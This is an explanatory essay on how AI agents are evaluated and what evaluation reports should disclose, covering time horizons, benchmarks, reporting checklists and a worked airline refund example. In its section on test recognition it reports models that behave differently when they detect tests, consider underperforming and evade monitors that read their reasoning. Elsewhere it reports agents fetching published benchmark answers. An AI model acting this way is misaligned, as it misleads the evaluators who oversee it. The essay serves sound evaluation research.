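In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

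The 27 hours are the time a person would need, and an agent that succeeds is usually much faster. That person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, so an experienced employee might need less time. A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its horizon can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

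Horizons also vary with the kind of work. According to a METR (2026) note on the limits of the measure, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so models may succeed more often on such tasks than on other work. An employer cannot simply delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

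### Why long tasks are hard to measure

With its original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Only 14 of those tasks take people eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite too. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, since one 27-hour task takes more than three working days. Most of the longer tasks in the original suite had no timed human attempts, so their lengths were estimated, and estimates that were consistently too high or too low could distort the apparent speed of progress.

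Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Extending a horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

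METR also included tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure does not cover those tasks.

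*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so the ratios include any error in that conversion. The companies may also measure success differently from METR. Even so, the ratios are so large that planning a research project around the published horizons would be unwise.

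### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a finding from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Using a test to predict ordinary behaviour assumes that the model behaves in much the same way outside the test, which may not hold if the model can tell the difference.

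Suppose an agent gives improper refunds in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 90% of the test runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). An airline whose real conversations never look like tests to the agent will see 10%. But if the agent gives improper refunds in 10% of runs whether or not it recognises them as tests, evaluators will correctly measure 10%, even if it recognises every test run.

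Signs that a model recognises a test do not show by themselves that its behaviour changed. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming in a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. A model may write that a task looks artificial without treating it any differently. If a newer model makes more such remarks, it could be mentioning its suspicions more often without having more of them.

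Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't provides weak evidence, because the tasks that look artificial may differ in other ways. Evaluators can get better evidence by running the same tasks with and without the features that reveal the test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly empty inbox. If the rate of rule-breaking changes, that is direct evidence that those features affect behaviour. If it doesn't change, the model may have recognised both versions as tests from some other clue, or recognition may have made no difference. The absence of remarks about being tested is not reassuring either, since OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

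A model's ability to recognize a test is less of a problem for claims about what the model can do. An agent that repairs a difficult fault has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. Test recognition is most problematic for claims about what a model usually does, such as whether it asks before charging a customer.

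### Tests built from real requests and whole projects

Test designers can make a test more like real work by taking its tasks from real work. Shi and colleagues built Trace2Eval from 20,000 anonymised sessions with coding agents, recorded in June and July 2026. They identified 14,603 sessions as involving code and labelled them by task type, technical field and user role, among other things. They then selected 300 sessions with a similar mix and narrowed them to 129 tasks. These tasks cover the range of requests that people make, whereas SWE-bench concentrates on fixing bugs.

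Shi and colleagues also favoured tasks that distinguish between agents, so the final selection is not a random sample and probably underrepresents requests that every agent can handle, which may be common at work. The software and files at the start of each task are partly reconstructed, so an agent may fail because it lacks something the original user had. The agent also starts with a request distilled from the session, and the user is not there to explain it.

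Real requests also rarely have a single right answer, so Shi and colleagues had experts write a rubric with 11 qualities, giving accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and the user's experience 15%. A language model collects evidence by reading and running the code, then scores each quality from 0 to 2. This captures faults that a correctness test can miss, such as an application that has working functions but no buttons for using them. But the score depends on the experts' weights and the model's judgment, and careful evaluators could dispute those more easily than the result of a unit test.

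*DeliverBench* tests an agent across a whole project. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 projects from real materials. The projects include a financial investigation, a set of legal contracts and a drug safety report, and contain 150 subtasks in total. New documents and feedback from simulated clients arrive as the work proceeds, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them.

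A project's process score is the average score of its subtasks when the agent first submits them. The final score covers the whole package, including whether the files agree with one another. For example, if a client corrects a payment amount, the agent has to both mention the correction in a note and change the schedule used in later calculations.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest final score, 65.0 out of 100. It also did best on the subtasks, but earned at least 90 points on only half of them. All seven systems' final scores were 11.3 to 18.5 points lower than their process scores. In one project, a closing memo and a task list gave conflicting accounts of what was holding up the work. In another, the records still showed a design decision as active after the client had replaced it.

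The final package has its own criteria, which may be harder to meet, so its lower scores do not necessarily mean that the work got worse during the project. The examples of contradictory files are better evidence that agents struggled to keep the work consistent. A more direct test would be to have experts correct an agent's early files halfway through, then compare the final package with one from an uncorrected run.

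Following whole projects also makes agents harder to compare. By the tenth subtask, one agent may be working from a sound financial model and another from a faulty one, so they no longer face the same problem. That is realistic, but the later score doesn't show which agent would do better with the same files. The benchmark has only 11 projects, so an unusual one can noticeably affect the average. Experts agreed with the automatic evaluator on 446 of 478 rubric decisions, or 93%, but that check covered one system on three projects.

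### When tests understate usefulness

Tests can also make an agent look less useful than it would be at work, where people explain what they want and correct mistakes. Whitfill and colleagues gave agents only one attempt at each patch, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. They therefore do not claim that the models could not write code that maintainers would merge, and they think better instructions could solve many of the problems.

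OpenAI notes that bug reports in public code projects were written for people who could discuss them at length. An agent without this help may fail because it had to guess something that a colleague would have told it.

In Trace2Eval, 19 combinations of model and scaffold improved by an average of 10.05 percentage points after receiving feedback on their first attempt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code improved by 19.28 points. But the feedback came from the same rubric that determined the score, so the agents effectively learned how the evaluators would mark their work. An ordinary user's feedback would probably be less precise.

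Evidence from actual software development is also encouraging. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that developers merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody timed a developer doing the same work. People and AI also produced the work together, so the results do not show what an agent could have done alone.

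The help that makes an agent useful also takes time. Suppose that a person needs H hours to do a task alone and C hours to instruct an agent and check its work, and that the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person spots every failure and then does the task from scratch, the expected time is

C + (1 − p)H.

If a task takes a person eight hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time, the person who redoes the failures spends an average of five hours per task when instructing and checking take one hour, but nine when they take five. An agent with the same success rate can therefore save three hours or waste one. The outcome can be worse if the person misses a failure, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

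In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The slowdown may not hold for newer models. An airline could run a similar trial by randomly assigning refund requests to staff with and without an agent, then comparing the total time spent, including corrections, and the errors that reached customers.

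## What evaluation reports should disclose

An airline that cannot run its own trial has to rely on someone else's report. If the report gives only a score, such as "90% on refunds", the airline does not know what software surrounded the model, who played the customer or how an agent that did nothing would have scored. Researchers have proposed several lists of what a report should contain, but the lists overlap less than one might expect because researchers wrote them to prevent different mistakes.

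### Four proposals

Xuan and colleagues want evaluators to describe the whole system, including its memory, tools and any simulated user. They also want evaluators to describe the protocol, which covers the starting state, the permitted actions, what the system can observe, when a run stops and what carries over to the next one. They compare this to the documentation that comes with a dataset. Without these details, two teams can publish scores on nominally the same benchmark after giving their agents different tools or numbers of retries. Xuan and colleagues also want benchmarks to introduce problems, such as misleading feedback or a partial failure, and reports to give the outcome, the process and the risks separately. They accept a combined score as a summary if the separate results appear beside it.

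The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 13 items on reporting, which mostly concern how far readers can trust a benchmark's scores. They include an estimate of how much known flaws affect the scores, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and results for people and a trivial agent on the same tasks.

Zhang and colleagues, who compared three scaffolds on SWE-bench, propose a Harness Card that describes the scaffold in seven layers:

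- *Execution*: where the agent runs, its time and step limits, and its access to files and the network
- *Tools*: which tools it has, how the scaffold describes them, and what error messages look like
- *Context*: how much text the model sees at once, and how the scaffold shortens or searches older material
- *Scheduling*: when the agent retries, delegates, returns to an earlier state or stops
- *Observability*: what the scaffold logs
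- *Verification*: how it checks the agent's output
- *Governance*: what the agent may do, and when a person has to approve

Shao and colleagues want evidence that the agent earned its score with the intended capability. A report would list which resources the agent could see and which the benchmark withheld, keep the trajectories, confirm that submissions were valid, and specify how much of the material auditors examined. It would also include how much a shortcut raised the score, where a comparison exists.

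| What the report states | Mistake it helps to prevent | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, scaffold and tools | Crediting the model with the scaffold's work | Zhang and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues |
| Starting state, limits and reset | Comparing scores from different conditions | Xuan and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues in part |
| Who or what played the user | Expecting the same result with other users | Xuan and colleagues |
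| Results when something goes wrong | Assuming that success on undisturbed runs carries over | Xuan and colleagues |
| Outcome, process and risk separately | Taking a correct result for proper conduct | Xuan and colleagues |
| Statistical uncertainty | Reading a chance difference as a real one | Zhu and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues |
| Scores of people and of a trivial agent | Taking easy passes for skill | Zhu and colleagues |
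| Known flaws and their estimated effect | Treating the score as exact | Zhu and colleagues; Shao and colleagues in part |
| Visible and withheld resources | Taking a copied answer for a solved problem | Shao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues in part |
| Share of runs audited | Taking "no shortcut found" for "no shortcut" | Shao and colleagues |

A Harness Card for τ-bench would have no field for describing the simulated customer, although Jain and Sandhu found that the choice of model for that role can change an agent's success rate considerably.

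A card can also look complete when it is not. Zhang and colleagues filled one in for their most elaborate scaffold, listing a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, a context of 32,000 tokens, a search that retrieves five earlier passages, and three attempts after a tool error. Network access is one of the card's minimum fields, but they do not state there or in their longer specification whether the agents could reach the internet. This is one of the first things a reader would want to know, because Liu and Han had to block access on the same benchmark after some models fetched the published fixes.

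Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from choosing the scaffold that gives its model the highest score. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good scaffolds once each on 50 tasks. If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The highest of the ten scores will then be, on average, about 5.5 points above the true success rate, even if the Harness Card is complete and accurate. A report therefore has to state how many configurations the evaluator tried.

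### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings from their work on the reliability of agents.

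Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (July 2026) builds on NIST's initial draft. It advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. It also addresses the ten-scaffold problem by advising evaluators who adjust their prompts or rubrics along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

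However, the guidance leaves out two large topics, the evaluation of agents and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, among others. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it gives no direct help with deciding what claims a score supports. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members were still discussing open questions about agents when they met in Seoul that month.

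The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for companies that have signed it. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, these companies have to show that others can reproduce their evaluations and that the results have internal and external validity. Internal validity means roughly that the result comes from what the evaluator set out to measure and not from a fault in the test.

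Two newer NIST projects cover related topics. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift for public comment from November to February 22. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. An airline could run one by giving an agent to only some of its refund staff. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes early research on software that checks an agent's citations against trusted documents and records each verdict and the reasons for it in a machine-readable audit trail. The software tests whether the documents support what the agent wrote, but not whether the agent acted properly.

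In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not released the text. Without it, outsiders cannot judge what it means for a company to have followed the framework.

### A published result with its conditions

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute also reported that the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

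Each condition limits a different claim. The safeguards were off, so the result concerns what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get the released products to do. The test also had no defenders, so the result does not show that the models would succeed against a company whose security staff respond to an intrusion. Both are reasonable choices for a test of capability. The extra access, however, was unintended, and only a rerun could settle whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Readers could not have known to raise that question without being told of the error.

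The result also covers only completed runs. A run that stops early counts neither for nor against the models, so readers need to know how many runs the institute started.

The result is still strong evidence of capability. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failure shows that the access alone was not enough. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

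### A model report for the airline

This invented report returns to the test in which an agent passed 36 of 40 refund requests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can this system resolve refund requests that reach the airline by text chat? |
| System | Model and version number; the airline's own scaffold; 13 tools; no internet access |
| Tasks | 40 requests drawn at random from last quarter's chats; the developers had not seen them |
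| Protocol | One run per request; at most 30 actions; a fresh database for each run |
| Customer | A language model with a private instruction. It gave its booking number too early in five runs, all of which passed |
| Grader | A program compares the final database with the correct one. Refund staff read all 40 logs and overturned no verdict |
| Outcome | 36 of 40 passed (90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%) |
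| Trivial agent | An agent that did nothing passed the six requests that called for a refusal. The tested system passed those six and 30 of the other 34 |
| Process | In three passing runs, the system paid before the customer had agreed, which the policy forbids |
| Risk | One failed run paid $240 too much. The other three failures paid too little or nothing |
| Shortcuts | The answers were on a separate machine. Staff saw no shortcut in any log |
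| Configurations tried | Three prompts, tested on 20 other requests. The developers made their choice before this test |
| Not tested | Real customers, failing tools, telephone calls, and disputes that last more than one conversation |

The results permit some sentences and rule out others:

| Sentence | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system passed 36 of 40 refund tests. | Yes | It describes only these runs |
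| On similar requests under the same conditions, its pass rate is probably between 77% and 96%. | Yes | The requests are a random sample |
| It passed 33 of 40 tests without paying before the customer agreed. | Yes | Staff read every log |
| The model can handle refunds. | No | The model ran in only one scaffold |
| The system is good at recognising improper requests. | No | Doing nothing passes the same six |
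| It rarely pays too much. | No | One case in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13% |
| It copes when the booking system fails. | No | No tool failed during the test |
| It makes fewer mistakes than our staff. | No | Nobody gave the staff the same requests |
| Nine in ten customers will receive the right refund. | No | A language model played every customer |

NIST designed its probes for citations in an agent's research, but the three questions behind them also apply to a press release: whether the source supports the claim, whether the claim conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The results support the sentence "The system resolved 90% of refund requests", but it fails the second question because it omits the three payments without agreement. "The system is ready for customers" fails the third because the results are not strong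 enough to support it.

Some of the claims that the evidence doesn't yet support would be easy to test. The airline could give its staff the same 40 requests, or make the refund tool fail once in every run. Testing the claim about overpayments would take much more work, because an accurate estimate of a rare error requires hundreds of requests.

### How far benchmarks comply

In their 2025 audit, Zhu and colleagues applied the 13 reporting items to ten well-known benchmarks and found that none met them all. Their item-by-item verdicts add up as follows:

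| Reporting item | Benchmarks that met it |
|---|---|
| Releases at least part of the data | 10 |
| Explains how the test relates to the capability | 10 |
| States whether it evaluates a model or a whole agent | 10 |
| Releases its scoring software | 9 |
| Describes efforts to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| Discusses the effect of flaws it cannot avoid | 6 |
| Reports the performance of people or another non-AI baseline | 6 |
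| Guards against leaked answers | 3 |
| Estimates the effect of remaining flaws in numbers | 3 |
| Explains how to read the results in light of the flaws | 2 |
| Plans regular updates | 1 |
| Reports statistical uncertainty | 1 |
| Reports the score of a trivial agent | 1 |

The average benchmark met seven items. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, met 12, τ-bench met six and SWE-bench Verified met four. Almost every benchmark released its materials, but very few published the numbers readers need to judge how much to trust a score. Only MLE-bench reported statistical uncertainty. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported results for something like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine.

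Even these totals are slightly inflated. Only two benchmarks met the item on reading the results, and both did so because the auditors had found no significant flaws to explain, rather than by giving guidance on how to read the results.

The auditors' verdicts also depended on what the benchmarks' makers had written. τ-bench earned full credit elsewhere in the checklist for manually verified answers and solvable tasks because its paper described such checks, but later reviews found problems in about half of its airline tasks. SWE-bench Verified scored zero on the item for describing efforts to correct flaws, which seems inconsistent with its use of 93 developers to screen tasks. A checklist can show that a benchmark's makers described a precaution, but showing whether it worked requires another test.

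The audit drew on benchmarks that major AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. It looked at the benchmarks' own papers and code, so it does not show how many companies name the scaffold or give an interval when they announce a new model.

### Logs, redaction and embedded assessors

Full logs let readers check a report's claims, but they can contain customers' details, test answers, confidential prompts or methods of attack. Evaluators can remove this material and still leave enough evidence for some claims. For example, readers can still tell whether a customer agreed to a booking if her name is replaced with a code, but not if her reply to "Shall I book this flight?" is deleted. Evaluators should therefore mark each gap in a redacted log, state what kind of material they removed and keep the events in order.

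If an evaluator cannot release a log at all, it can publish the log's content hash. Anyone who later gains access to the log can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published. The hash does not show that the log was complete at that time.

The other option is to let outsiders read the records inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

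OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

Such assessors can address selective reporting, which no form solves, because they may be able to see runs that the company left out of its report. If a developer tried ten scaffolds and published the best, the other nine are in its internal records. How much the assessors find will depend on their time and, at OpenAI, on the agreed scope. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners act under public authority, while METR has access because Anthropic granted it.

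Redaction can also remove the most important condition on a result. Without the sentence about extra starting access, the rest of the AI Security Institute's report would still have been true, but readers would have drawn too strong a conclusion. Assessors can reduce this risk by stating how much the company removed and whether their conclusion still follows from what remains. A delay can cause similar harm if buyers choose a model before the assessment is published.

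### Objections

Small groups can report most of the fields with little extra work, because anyone who ran the test already knows the step limit, the tools and the number of prompts tried. Repeated runs and human checks cost money. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with nine pairings of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, cost about $216 in model fees, and they recommend a minimum of only two models and two scaffolds. Harder tests are far more expensive. A single run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the AI Security Institute's network cost a median of $168, so ten runs would cost about $1,700, excluding human review of the logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A small group can make a narrower claim, such as one about 40 requests in one scaffold, and report it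 fully.

A company can fill in a Harness Card without publishing its scaffold's code or prompts. It can state, for example, that the scaffold summarises older steps and retries a failed tool three times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies compete on their scaffolds, but how much a company has to reveal depends on what it claims. If it says "Our refund agent passed 36 of 40 requests", the airline can check that without knowing how the product works. If it says "Our model is better than theirs", it has to give enough detail to rule out the scaffold as the explanation.

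*Published tests leak.* Good evidence supports this objection, since agents have found benchmark answers online and used them. The checklist favours both open data and a private test set. Zhu and colleagues show how to combine them in a worked example for the database benchmark BIRD, which releases practice questions and keeps others back for testing. NIST is taking a similar approach with a programme that grades models on data exclusive to it (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), to keep them from seeing the test data in advance (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

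Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking its tasks, which is how they found the faults in τ-bench's airline tasks. A private test therefore needs a few trusted outside readers. Hiding the questions may also not be enough for an interactive test because, as Xuan and colleagues point out, a system can learn how a predictable simulated user or grader behaves without seeing an answer. They recommend holding back whole environments as well as individual tasks.

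*Early standards narrow what people test.* If every report has a box for task success and none for the customer's experience, designers will work on task success. Xuan and colleagues share this worry and would standardise how evaluators specify and report claims, but let them vary the environments, counterparts and scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading favours qualities a machine can easily score. Its own first guidance document covers automated tests and leaves agents for later, which suggests that this pressure affects standards bodies too. A "not tested" field helps by making omissions visible, but only those that somebody thinks to list. A form developed for coding agents will not include a question about customers who are upset or speak little English, which an airline would need to consider.

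### Correcting an inference or letting readers check it

When a claim's only fault is that it is too broad, disclosure can correct it without anyone rerunning the evaluation. Once a report names the scaffold and the sample, "the model can handle refunds" can be narrowed to "this system passed 36 of 40 refund requests".

Disclosing how a score was produced lets readers find errors in it but does not correct them. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench's grading rule in 2024, and anyone could have worked out from it that an agent that does nothing would pass some tasks. The size of the problem became known only after Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent the following year.

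Zhu and colleagues' example report for BIRD shows that a report can mislead even with every field filled in. It includes the rate of wrong answer keys, adjusted scores and an interval, but the adjustment may go in the wrong direction. Because they printed the error rate and the formula, readers can question the adjustment by redoing the calculation under a different assumption.

A disclosed condition can suggest an explanation for a result without confirming it. Zhang and colleagues published their step limit, so a reader can suspect that it exaggerated the differences between scaffolds, but only a rerun with a higher limit would settle the question.

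A disclosure can also go out of date, so the airline's report needs a date and version numbers. If the airline replaces the model a month later, the 36 passes came from a system no longer in use, and the airline has to run the 40 requests again.
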